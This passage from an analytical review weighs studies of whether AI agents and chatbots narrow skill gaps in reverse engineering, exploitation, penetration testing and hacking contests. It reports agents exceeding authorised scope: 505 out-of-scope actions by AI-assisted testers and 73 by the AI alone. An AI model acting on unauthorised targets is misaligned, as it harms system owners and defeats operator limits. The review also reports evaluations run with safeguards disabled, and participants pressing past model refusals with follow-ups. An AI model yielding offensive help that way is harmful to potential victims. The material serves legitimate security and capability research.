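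This fits the Argentine experiment, where participants had to evaluate the AI's diagnosis but the diagnosis was usually good. The bottom row is closer to BCG's brand case, in which both groups do worse with AI. The example predicts that the gap also widens in that case, but we can't tell from the published averages whether it did.

The example doesn't fully explain the Kenyan result, because in it a wrong answer is no worse than failing the task. For a business owner, bad advice can be worse than no advice. Suppose a good suggestion raises profits by 20% and a bad one cuts them by 20%. An owner who picks a good one 80% of the time gains 12% on average, while one who does so 30% of the time loses 8%. The same list of suggestions then helps one business and harms the other, even if at least half of the suggestions are good.

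METR's first trial fits the judgement explanation poorly. The developers in it knew their projects well and should have been good at judging AI-written code, but they still took longer with AI. An expert who can write code quickly may spend more time checking the AI's code than they save by using it. Good judgement may therefore protect experts from wrong answers without making them faster.

It is also unclear which skill people need. BCG's training in prompts did not help consultants notice the AI's wrong answer, and may have made them worse at it. Anand and Idan's measure combines skill at asking questions with skill at checking answers, so their main result cannot separate the two.

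They did run a smaller experiment on how students ask ChatGPT questions. They gave some of the novices using ChatGPT a list of topics to cover in a set order. Novices were students who had answered fewer than 8 of 15 questions correctly on a test before the study. Those with the list scored 45% on the exam, compared with 38% for novices who had ChatGPT but no list, and the standard deviation of their scores was 14 points rather than 22. The students who were worst at using AI seemed to benefit most. Both the higher average and this pattern were only marginally significant. Another group studied for an extra hour a day without the list and scored 37%, so more time did not have the same effect.

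Weaker students therefore probably struggled partly because they didn't know what to ask. To test the role of judging answers as directly, researchers would have to give some people answers an expert had checked and others the same answers unchecked, then compare the skill gap in the two groups.

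## Reverse engineering: a skill that attackers and defenders share

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code, the text that programmers write. A compiler turns that text into machine code and usually drops the names and comments that explained it. A decompiler turns the machine code back into something like source code, but analysts still have to work out what each part is for.

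Defenders reverse engineer malware to learn what it does and how to remove it. Attackers use the same skill to find flaws in software whose makers keep the source code private. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about 732,000 new malicious files a day. It also reports that 46.5% of the vulnerabilities in a leading catalogue of real attacks come from vendors that do not release source code.

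Reverse engineering is slow. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019) cites a study in which people took an average of 39 minutes to answer common questions about malware fragments of fewer than 150 lines.

Attackers and defenders both use reverse engineering, so an experiment on it is evidence about both. If we instead compared a study of hackers with a separate study of security analysts, any difference in how much AI helped might come from the studies' different tasks or tools.

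### A chatbot inside the decompiler

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) recorded over 109 hours of reverse engineering by 24 novices and 24 experts in 2024 and 2025. Participants classed themselves as novices or experts, and the novices had two years' experience on average, compared with six for the experts.

Each participant analysed two programs, a small server and an encrypted file manager, and explained in writing how someone could read a protected file. Both programs had fewer than 500 lines, divided into 26 functions (self-contained blocks of code). For one program, chosen at random, participants could use an AI assistant inside the decompiler. The assistant could summarise or rename pieces of code, identify well-known algorithms, look for vulnerabilities and answer questions. Participants chose among models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

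Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8. Basque and colleagues divided the score by the minutes spent to get an "understanding rate". With AI, the novices' rate rose by about 98%, from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute. The experts' rate was about 0.08, and AI did not significantly change it. If the experts' rate stayed at 0.08, AI closed about three-quarters of the gap between novices and experts, but this estimate is rough because the figures are heavily rounded.

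Elsewhere, the paper gives the novices' unaided rate as 0.06, which would make their gain only about 17%. The 0.06 probably averages sessions with and without AI, because the scores reported next to it match the averages for all sessions. So the 98% gain is probably correct. Regression to the mean can't explain that gain, since the researchers did not sort people by their scores.

But a novice who matches an expert's understanding rate has not necessarily understood as much. Someone who earns 3 points in 30 minutes has a higher rate than someone who earns 6 points in 75 minutes. Basque and colleagues found no significant difference between novices with AI and experts, but with 24 people in each group, they could easily have missed a real one. Novices' results with AI also varied widely. Among participants with AI, novices were five of the ten best performers and nine of the ten worst.

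The scoring may also have favoured people with AI. Five of the 14 checkpoints across the two programs rewarded participants for naming a standard algorithm. AI accurately named 85% of the functions that implemented such algorithms, compared with 66% for people. On the other functions, AI scored 57% and people 65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing which algorithm a program uses is useful to a real analyst, but a novice can copy the name without understanding how the rest of the program works.

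### Which help worked

AI summaries were the most useful feature. Participants did better when they read a summary of a function and then renamed the function themselves. Names that participants chose were associated with higher scores, but names and comments that AI inserted were not. Basque and colleagues suggest that people come to understand code partly by naming it, a step they skip when AI does it for them.

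Asking early also seemed to help. Eleven participants typically asked all their questions about a function the first time they looked at it, and they averaged 0.13 points a minute, compared with 0.08 for everyone using AI. The best ten performers asked roughly half as many questions per function as the worst ten, but people who are stuck naturally ask more, so this does not show that asking more questions did any harm.

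Experts gained less than novices even though they asked the AI nearly as many questions (728 compared with 789). At Alibaba, by contrast, weaker workers gained more partly because they used the assistant more. Overall, the experts gained almost nothing. AI helped them get through some standard algorithms up to 2.4 times as fast, but with it they took at least three times as long on two functions that the researchers had written specially for the test.

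Previous experience using AI for reverse engineering made no detectable difference to how much people benefited. This is a little surprising, because in Anand and Idan's study, students who were good at questioning ChatGPT learned more from it. But much of the help here came from ready-made commands, so skill at questioning the AI could make less difference.

Asking the AI to find a vulnerability was the request most likely to backfire. Three participants did this and then reported a flaw that did not exist. They spent at least 231% more time than average on that code, and Basque and colleagues said in a conference talk that all three submitted wrong solutions. The researchers detected only these three hallucinations in 1,517 AI responses. However, participants used the vulnerability command 34 times, so if all three hallucinations came from it, it misled people about 9% of the time. People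 who used the command more also had lower scores.

The paper found mistaken claims in 20 of the 96 written explanations, but half of those 20 were by people working without AI. It therefore doesn't support a summary by EURECOM, the French research institute where one of the authors works, which says that AI suggestions sent people after false leads in about 20% of sessions.

### Agents on the same two programs

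*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents on the same programs without a human. Each of nine models attempted each program five times, using the same decompiler. An AI model graded the explanations and agreed with human graders on 94.5% of the decisions sampled. The maximum score was now seven points.

For comparison, the researchers ranked the 48 people from the first experiment by understanding rate on each program. Some of the top ten probably had AI help because the ranking included everyone, though the paper elsewhere describes the top ten as unassisted.

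| | Server (out of 7) | File manager (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom 10 people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Doria and colleagues used a non-inferiority test because, in a study this small, finding no significant difference would not show that agents are as good as people. They started by assuming that an agent was more than one point worse than the top human group, and rejected that assumption only if the data made it very unlikely.

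As a group, the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models averaged 0.43 points less than the top people on the file manager. The data made a gap larger than 0.92 unlikely, so the group passed. On the server, it averaged 1.5 points less and the gap could plausibly have been as large as 2.21, so it failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, lowered the group's average. Tested individually, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed on both programs.

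A one-point margin matters because one of the points for the file manager was for spotting the flaw that exposes other users' data, and an agent could pass while sometimes missing it. But the three agents' average scores were close to or above those of the top people, and the agents took about 11 minutes per program, while the top people took 75 minutes on the server and 47 on the file manager. The agents scored about 0.6 points a minute, roughly eight times the rate of the novices with a chatbot.

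The chatbots in the first experiment helped novices catch up with experts. Within about two years, agents could do the same task as well as the best people in either group. For these two programs, it now hardly matters whether a chatbot helps novices more than experts, because anyone who can run one of the three agents can get a good answer. In Peh and colleagues' terms, the AI floor is now so high that the user's skill can add little. Researchers have since retested a set of attack challenges with agents too.

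Experts may still have an advantage when they use agents. Doria and colleagues did not compare novices and experts using the agents, so their study can't show whether experts would be better at noticing a wrong answer or recovering from a failed run. They also acknowledge that some models may have been trained on the programs' source code, because it was already public.

### Larger and better-protected programs

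Both experiments used small programs and allowed only static analysis, which means reading the code without running it. Real analysts can also run a program and watch what it does. Neither test program had the protections that malware authors and some software companies add to make their code harder to read.

Program size matters because the agents relied on their context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. They jumped around the program and read nearly all of it. On the server, about 86% of people's views were of code they had already seen, compared with 8% for the three best agents. In a sample of 4,000 real programs, the full decompiled code of 1.9% of Linux system programs and 39.1% of Windows applications would not fit even in a window of a million tokens (word fragments). Agents would have to read those programs more selectively. A model may also fail to understand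 a program that does fit.

Spence and colleagues tested agents on programs nearly 40 times as long, averaging about 16,900 lines. They wrote 19 programs from scratch so that no model could have seen them, and made 262 versions of them, many with added protections. Agents could run the programs as well as read them, and had to complete six tasks to fully solve a version. GPT-5.5 fully solved 3.8% of the versions, GPT-5.6 Sol 31.5% and GPT-6 Astra 82.3%.

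These percentages leave out attempts that produced no gradable result. GPT-6 Astra often refused for safety reasons, and solved only 57% of all 262 versions. With its safeguards and budget limits removed, it solved 88% on an average attempt. So GPT-5.5 failed on larger programs, but a model released later in 2026 had little difficulty with them.

### Why equal uplift need not bring equal benefit

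Suppose AI helps attackers and defenders understand programs equally well. They may still benefit unequally, because they do different things with that understanding.

An attacker has to turn a flaw into a working attack. Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CyberBinGym* with 100 real flaws in widely used software. They gave agents the machine code of each program before and after a security update, but not the source code or a description of the flaw. Providers had turned off the models' safeguards for the main tests.

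| | Found the flaw | Carried out a working attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were almost equally good at finding the flaws, but GPT-5.6 carried out more than three times as many attacks. An attacker using either model would benefit more from progress in exploiting programs than from further progress in understanding them.

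A defender facing the same flaw may not need to understand it, because the software's maker has already fixed it. The defender needs to install the update before someone attacks, and AI that reads code faster does little to speed up installation. Wijayadi and colleagues note that almost two months after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in encryption software, 3% of the secure sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable. Updates can also help attackers by revealing the flaw they fix. On 20 of the tasks, access to the updated program raised GPT-5.6's rate of successful attacks from 10% to 25%.

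Defenders gain more directly when they analyse malware, because understanding the file is most of the job. Microsoft built an agent for this and reports on its *Project Ire* page that, in early tests on Windows drivers, 98% of the files the agent flagged were malicious and it caught 83% of the malicious files. In a harder test, it caught only about a quarter of the malware (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Those results date from August 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

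Malware developers also try to make their code unreadable. In Spence and colleagues' tests, added protections cut the average score out of 6 from 4.69 to 2.50 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 5.33 to 0.32 for Claude Fable 5.1, but by only 0.10 for GPT-6 Astra. Attackers face similar obstacles when they study protected commercial software, but they can often choose an easier target, while defenders have to deal with whatever malware arrives.

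Attackers may also find it easier to tell when an agent is right. Without its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of versions at least once in four attempts, but for 69 of the 262 versions it gave both successful and unsuccessful answers, so someone still has to pick the right one. An attacker can often test an answer by trying the attack on a private copy of the software. A defender checking whether an infected computer is now clean may have no equally decisive test, and still needs enough skill to judge the agent's report.

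## Novice attackers: the RAND trial and its retest with agents

Besides reading code, an attacker has to find a weak point in the target, exploit it and gain control. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, tested whether a chatbot helped people with all of these steps. They recruited 62 employees of Meta, which makes the Llama models. Half were experts in attacking systems. The others, the novices, had technical backgrounds but were not security experts. Each person spent an hour on a capture-the-flag challenge with search engines but no AI, then an hour on a similar challenge with Llama 3 405B.

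With AI, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and spent about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and spent less than two minutes less on each. At face value, the gap in completed phases narrowed, but neither group's change was statistically significant, and no novice finished either challenge.

Everyone did the challenge without AI first, so they had an hour's practice before using the chatbot. Novices probably had more to learn from that hour than experts did, so the gap could have narrowed even if the AI didn't help. Other problems could have hidden a benefit. Some volunteers' AI sessions may have run into scheduled meetings, and some volunteers hesitated to interrupt the chatbot's answers because observers wanted the full output. Wan and colleagues say the study could detect only large effects.

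Llama 3 models also tried to attack a computer by themselves in 85 runs, and every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. So a novice in mid-2024 would probably have gained little from using these models as either chatbots or agents.

### The RAND trial

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned a larger trial from RAND to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, in tiers ranging from novices to technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The researchers randomly gave half of them access to AI chatbots. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

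Participants had eight hours to work on the challenges, which included three attack chains, each a series of questions that led from the start of an attack to its end. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants who finished by 5. If the technical participants started ahead, the gap between the groups narrowed by 13 points. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster.

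Most of the estimates for finishing a chain were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed. The speed figures cover only people who finished. If AI let some slow workers finish who would otherwise have run out of time, the figures understate the time it saved everyone else.

A trial of this size could easily miss a substantial benefit from AI. As a rough calculation, suppose half the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and 30% finished the easiest chain without AI and 48% with it. That 18-point difference would be about seven people, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 39 points. If the true effect were 18 points, a trial like this would have only a 38% chance of finding a significant effect. The true effect would have to be about 30 points for that chance to reach 80%.

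The comparison between novices and technical participants is weaker still. If the technical participants went from 60% to 65%, the interval around the 13-point narrowing runs from about −17 to 43 points, so AI could easily have widened the gap. A trial would need about 1,700 people, eleven times as many as RAND had, for an 80% chance of detecting a narrowing of that size. The RAND trial is therefore weak evidence that chatbots helped novice attackers more, and even weaker evidence that they did not. Aguirre and colleagues call it "limited evidence" and say it may reflect the same levelling of skills that other studies have found.

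Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. This suggests that the best chatbots of August 2025 could not get most non-experts through a difficult attack in a day, which is useful evidence about the level of danger. But it cannot show that AI narrows skill gaps, because if both groups score close to zero without AI, there is hardly any gap to close.

### Help with getting started

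Scores on the separate questions within each chain are more informative because they count partial progress. Novices gained most on the first few questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some of the basic skills they lacked, the motivation to keep going, or both. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance throughout the attack.

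Beginners probably need the most help at the start. Schachner and Wachter say in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) that capture-the-flag contests are hard for novices to enter because the tools are complex and it is unclear how to use them together. A chatbot can explain what a tool is for and what to try first, even if it can't solve the whole challenge.

AI help that only gets novices started adds little to the number of attacks they complete. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a novice has a 60% chance of getting through each. The novice finishes 8% of the time (0.6⁵). If AI raises only the first step's chance to 90%, the novice finishes 12% of the time. If it raises every step's chance to 90%, the novice finishes 59% of the time.

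A single difficult step can also hold back an otherwise capable attacker. Someone with a 90% chance of success on each of four steps and a 10% chance on the fifth completes all five 7% of the time, but 33% of the time if AI raises that last chance to 50%. This supports RAND's recommendation that researchers measure uplift on such bottlenecks, where a small improvement in the AI could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

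The importance of motivation is harder to judge. A study participant loses little by giving up, so early success with a chatbot may be what keeps them going. A criminal who expects to profit already has a reason to continue and would gain less from encouragement. But many would-be attackers may be no more committed than the participants were. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies' security teams to prepare for attackers who persist longer with AI's help.

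Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused by a model, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. This slowed them down, so an equally capable model without safeguards might have helped more than the safeguarded models in the trial. But refusals are unlikely to be the only reason the gains were small, because half of the AI users had no requests refused, and Meta found no significant gain in a trial without its additional safeguards.

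### The same challenges with agents

RAND researchers then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agents solved every challenge, each in less than an hour. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only when a process stopped responding.

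| | Trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 to January 2026 | Published June 2026 |
| AI | Chatbots from 2025 | Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Who carried out the attack | The participant | The agent |
| Time | Eight hours allowed | Under an hour per challenge |
| Result on the harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | Agents solved all of them |
| Cost of using the models | – | Under $20 in total |

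These results are compatible because the trial and the retest measured different things. Participants in the trial attempted the attack themselves with a chatbot's help. They had to understand its advice, carry it out, describe what happened and notice when the advice was wrong. A novice could fail at any of these even if the chatbot had the knowledge to complete the attack. In the retest, people started an AI agent that planned and carried out the attack and received the results directly, so the user's lack of skill could make the attack fail at far fewer points. In the five-step example, an agent can improve the odds at every step, including those where a novice would not have known what to ask.

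The models had also improved. AISI tracks their progress by how long human experts need for the security tasks the models can complete. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of task models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, it would more than triple between August 2025, when the trial's newest chatbots came out, and April 2026, RAND's date for the capabilities in its retest. If the harder chains were only slightly too difficult in 2025, better models might explain much of the change.

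Some evidence also suggests that working as an agent matters in itself. The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on simulated attacks of 32 and 7 steps. Models got further when they could use more computing power during the attack, and each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount of progress. An agent that works without pause can use far more computing power than a chatbot that waits for someone to type. RAND changed both the models and how they were used between its two studies, so comparing the studies cannot show how much each change contributed.

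No novices took part in the retest. RAND's researchers ran the agents, and the claim that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same is inferred from how simple their prompts were. The inference is reasonable, but a real novice might not realise that a process had stopped, or might give up during installation. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical people would find the installation daunting, but point out that a chatbot can help. Experienced testers may also get more out of the same agents on harder targets.

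RAND's trial could not establish whether chatbots narrowed the gap between novices and technical people. With AI agents, the minimum performance on the same challenges is now so high that there is probably hardly any gap left to measure.

The figures for time and cost are harder to interpret because at least one attempt did not start from scratch. The agent used progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues warn that the same could happen in real systems. If a company only partly repairs the damage from a break-in, an agent may use what the last intruder left behind to get in faster and more cheaply.

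Before agents, unskilled attackers usually depended on code that more skilled people had written. An agent can now write and run such code on demand. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled people will be able to break into many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Their claim is about known weaknesses that the owner has failed to fix. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports AI-assisted attacks from the autumn of 2026 that also fit this pattern.

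### Targets that nobody defends

RAND's challenges had no active defenders to notice a failed attempt, block the attacker or fix the weakness partway through, so an agent could make many mistakes and still win. The designers of a capture-the-flag challenge also make sure there is a way in, which an attacker on a real network can't count on. Sperisen and colleagues say future tests should include active defenders, although such tests cost more and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

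Passive targets are still common in research. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) describes tests on a simulated network with no active defender and says that the results do not show how agents would cope with one.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has now tested models on a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker, but still with no security team watching. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and AISI had turned off the model's safeguards. A novice using the public version would not have these advantages.

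*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes a contest with AI agents on both sides. Each team attacked its opponents while defending an identical system, which it had to keep available so that it couldn't stop every attack by switching the system off. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports no statistically significant difference between how well agents attacked and how well they defended in that contest.

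Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also ran attacks on the same simulated networks with and without an AI defender. On two small test networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag without a defender and none against the best of three defensive set-ups. On a military network, it took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. On a company network, the defender slowed the attacker to about a third of its speed and reduced the number of machines it took over by 45%. A smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times sooner on that network, but the attacker still took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

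These results suggest that attack tests on passive targets can greatly overstate an agent's chances against a defended network. Several of the researchers work for a company that develops security AI, and others work for the company that supplied the military and company networks, so they have a commercial interest. Reporting the best of three set-ups also makes the defenders look slightly better, because a real security team has to choose one set-up before the attack.

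*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 more contests in which the attacker was Opus 4.6, one of the models in RAND's retest. An AI defender had 30 minutes to prepare. The attacker compromised the company network in all ten attempts and the military network in none. This pattern held whichever model defended and whichever state-backed hacking group the attacker was told to imitate.

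The defenders may be only partly responsible for the result on the military network. The contests lasted about six hours, but an unopposed attacker had needed about 48 hours to take over all of that network, compared with four for the company one. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have changed the outcome, because the attackers had run out of options and were repeating the same searches.

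They also argue that individuals can now operate like state-backed hackers. That claim goes beyond what the experiment tested, because specialists built the attacking agents and wrote their instructions. A novice with an ordinary coding agent might do worse on the company network, where the specialists' agents succeeded every time.

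## Penetration testers and hacking contests: what experts still add

Penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, have more room to use expertise than the participants in RAND's trial because their work is more open-ended. Testers have no flag to recover, and nobody knows in advance how many weaknesses there are or how far an intruder could get. They have to choose where to look, decide when they have enough evidence to report a weakness, and avoid systems the owner has not authorized them to attack.

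### Forty testers on one network

The best evidence comes from the trial of 20 matched pairs of penetration testers in *Beyond Automation*. One tester in each pair could use Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to attack their own copy of a simulated company network, starting with a single address and a list of permitted targets. They had to break into the outermost part first, because the three internal networks were not directly reachable from outside.

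The researchers scored each proven weakness from one point, for minor information, to eight, for complete control of a system. They also ran the same AI once by itself.

| | Testers without AI | Testers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Median score | 13 | 56.5 | – |
| Best score | 158 | 135 | – |
| Mean number of weaknesses found | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Found a weakness on an internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
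| Out-of-scope actions (total) | 8 | 505 | 73 |

The tester with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. AI also seems to have brought typical testers closer to the best. The best score was 12 times the median without AI (158 / 13) and 2.4 times the median with it (135 / 56.5). These ratios depend heavily on two individuals, but the best tester's share of their group's total points was also lower with AI (10%) than without it (30%).

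Much of the difference came from whether testers got into the internal networks. Without AI, three testers got in and found weaknesses on an average of 8.0 systems, while the other 17 averaged 1.6. With AI, 13 got in and averaged 7.8 systems, while the other seven averaged 1.9. So AI made getting in much more common, but testers who got in with AI found weaknesses on no more systems, on average, than those who got in without it.

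The narrower spread does not directly show that AI helped less experienced testers more. The researchers did not report scores by experience level, and the four levels had only three, ten, six and one participants in each half of the trial, too few for a reliable comparison. Even the least experienced participants had worked on real testing projects. The spread may also have narrowed partly because luck mattered less with AI, since a tester without it who found no way into the internal networks had little chance of a high score.

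### NeuroGrid

Hacking contests involve far more people than this trial, but their comparisons are less careful. In November 2025, Hack The Box, a company that runs contests and sells security training, held NeuroGrid, a three-day contest in which human teams and AI teams attempted the same 36 challenges. The AI teams connected agents to the contest platform and could supervise them. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers the 958 human teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge.

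| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate, as a multiple of human teams' | AI teams' speed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 43% |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | – |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 312% |

The multiple falls as teams get better, which suggests that AI helps weaker teams more in relative terms. The number of challenges solved may not fit this pattern. Hack The Box also gives solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, apparently counting only teams that solved something. Across all teams, the rates are about 19.6% and 7.4%, a difference of 12 percentage points.

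Among the top 5% of teams, a multiple of 1.69 means a difference of more than 12 percentage points if the human teams solved over 18% of the challenges, which they almost certainly did. So the gap between top and average teams probably shrank as a ratio but grew in the number of challenges solved.

The 3.2 figure is also higher than the ratio of about 2.7 that these overall rates imply. Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged them, so a challenge that hardly anyone solved counts as much as an easy one.

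The results for speed are less clear. Hack The Box says in its press release that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower (than comparable human teams, according to IT Brief New Zealand) and often got stuck in unproductive loops. Yet the report says AI teams as a whole were 43% faster, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were marginally slower on average. The report used median times, and Help Net Security may have used a different average.

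As in the RAND trial, the speed figures leave out those who failed, so AI could look slower if it helps weak teams finish challenges slowly that they would otherwise have failed. This matters less among the top teams, since many of them would have solved the challenges with or without AI. The top AI teams' large speed advantage therefore suggests that AI can widen the gap in speed even when it narrows the gap in what people can do.

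Only a human team solved all 36 challenges. The best AI team solved 32, and three of the challenges were not solved by any AI team. AI teams had their largest advantage on medium challenges (3.89 times the human solve rate), compared with 2.40 times on very easy ones and 2.97 on hard ones.

The main problem with NeuroGrid as evidence is that teams chose their category. People who could connect an agent to a hacking contest in 2025 were probably keen and technically skilled, whereas more than half of the active human teams solved nothing. Hack The Box also ranked teams by their contest results, so a low-ranked team was not necessarily inexperienced. If it ranked the two categories separately, the top 5% of AI teams included only six teams. The company also has a commercial interest, since its report recommends more training in both security and the use of AI.

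### Who brought agents in 2026

Hack The Box's May 2026 contest for company teams is better evidence about who uses AI agents than about how much the agents help. According to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, 54 teams had accounts designated for AI agents, including 17 of the top 25 teams but only 16 of the next 75. If strong teams adopt agents first, the gap between teams can widen even if agents would help weaker teams more.

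The agents' accounts earned only 4.6% of all points in the contest. People may also have used AI through their own accounts, which this figure would not include.

Fifteen teams solved every challenge in 2026, compared with three in 2025 and two in 2024. The median solve came 13.8 hours into the contest, down from 26.1 hours in 2024. Better AI may explain some of this, but the challenges and the teams also changed. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* points out that the data cannot separate these causes.

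### Skill with AI and knowledge of security

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at which skills people need, using a study of 41 of the 95 entrants in a university contest. Entrants had 24 hours to attempt 17 new challenges and could use an assistant that ran on Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025.

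Participants rated their own knowledge of security and reported how many security challenges they had previously solved with AI. Of those with little security knowledge but plenty of practice with AI, 64% earned medium or high scores. Of those with neither, 85% solved at most one challenge. Two of the three people who knew about security but had little practice with AI also solved at most one. The highest scorers tended to have both security knowledge and practice with AI.

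This suggests that skill with AI can partly replace security knowledge, but the groups were tiny. The 64% is probably seven people out of 11. The measure of AI skill also counts security challenges, so people who scored highly on it had also practised security. Since everyone could use the assistant, the study can't measure how much it helped.

In the chat logs, the skilled users told the AI what they had already found and what they suspected, which pointed it towards a plausible approach. Some of the weakest teams repeatedly submitted the same challenge, hoping for a better answer. People with little AI practice succeeded in 27% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 62% for those with more.

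Even experienced participants rarely questioned the AI's suggestions. They rejected fewer than 1% of the commands it proposed and typically sent back the result within 23 seconds. The designer of the challenges thought some participants were just acting as an interface between the AI and the computer.

An agent can do that part of the work without a person. Tang and colleagues tested four agent systems on the same challenges, each with three Claude models. The best combination, a private agent with Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 points in about four hours of running time, enough for second place, and cost less than $100 in model fees. Claude Code, which is widely available, scored 4,600 and would have tied for third. Someone who knew little about security or AI might therefore have done better by starting an agent than by working with the chatbot.

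This may be less likely against tougher opponents. 유 (2026) reports in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* that an AI entrant finished 18th in the general division of the Codegate finals, an international contest held in Seoul in July 2026.

Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, also found an advantage for agents in a 2025 student contest held across three regions. Entries that used autonomous agents, or combined agents with human guidance, completed more of the challenges that required repeated testing and tool use. However, the contest gave bonus marks for autonomous approaches, which may have attracted stronger teams to them.

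### Direction and depth

Agents can still benefit from a few well-chosen hints. In Tang and colleagues' study, the private agent's developers returned to the five challenges it had failed, and with their guidance it solved two. This raised its score to 5,700, which would have won the contest.

In one of these challenges, the agent had spent its whole budget trying to run a program that needed a screen, on a computer without one. A person told it to read the code instead, supplied a file it could not download, and suggested it search more of the program. The developers knew where the agent had already failed, so contestants without that knowledge might not have improved its score as much.

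The penetration testers in *Beyond Automation* also guided their AI. All 20 began by giving it the whole task, but they then intervened 1,131 times in total. In nearly half of these interventions they set the AI's next step, and in about a fifth they restricted or stopped what it was doing.

When the researchers ran the AI by itself, it kept attacking a website-management program. It found many weaknesses but no way into the internal networks. One tester whose AI got stuck on the same program redirected it to a finance application, and from there the AI got further inside. Of the 13 testers who got inside with AI, 12 first entered through that application.

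Some useful interventions required little more than persistence, and a determined novice might have made them too. When one AI reported that it had run out of options, the tester told it to keep looking, and it eventually got into the internal networks. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped.

Other interventions drew on experience. The tester with the best AI-assisted score noticed that an attack was taking longer than expected and asked the AI to investigate. The AI found the problem and then took full control of an internal machine. This tester intervened 83 times and scored 135, while another, whose AI processed about the same amount of text, intervened 14 times and scored 12.

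Across all 20 testers, those who intervened more tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical). But testers also have more decisions to make when an attack succeeds, so this doesn't show that intervening more would raise someone's score.

The testers without AI found 16 weaknesses that nobody with AI found, 11 of them serious. Two of the three who got into the internal networks did so through the network's gateway. Only one person with AI tried that route, by explicitly telling the AI to, and the attempt failed.

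As a group, the testers with AI still found more different weaknesses, 104 compared with 62. But they all used the same model, which tended to lead them along the same paths. A company that tests its network with only one model might therefore miss the same weaknesses each time.

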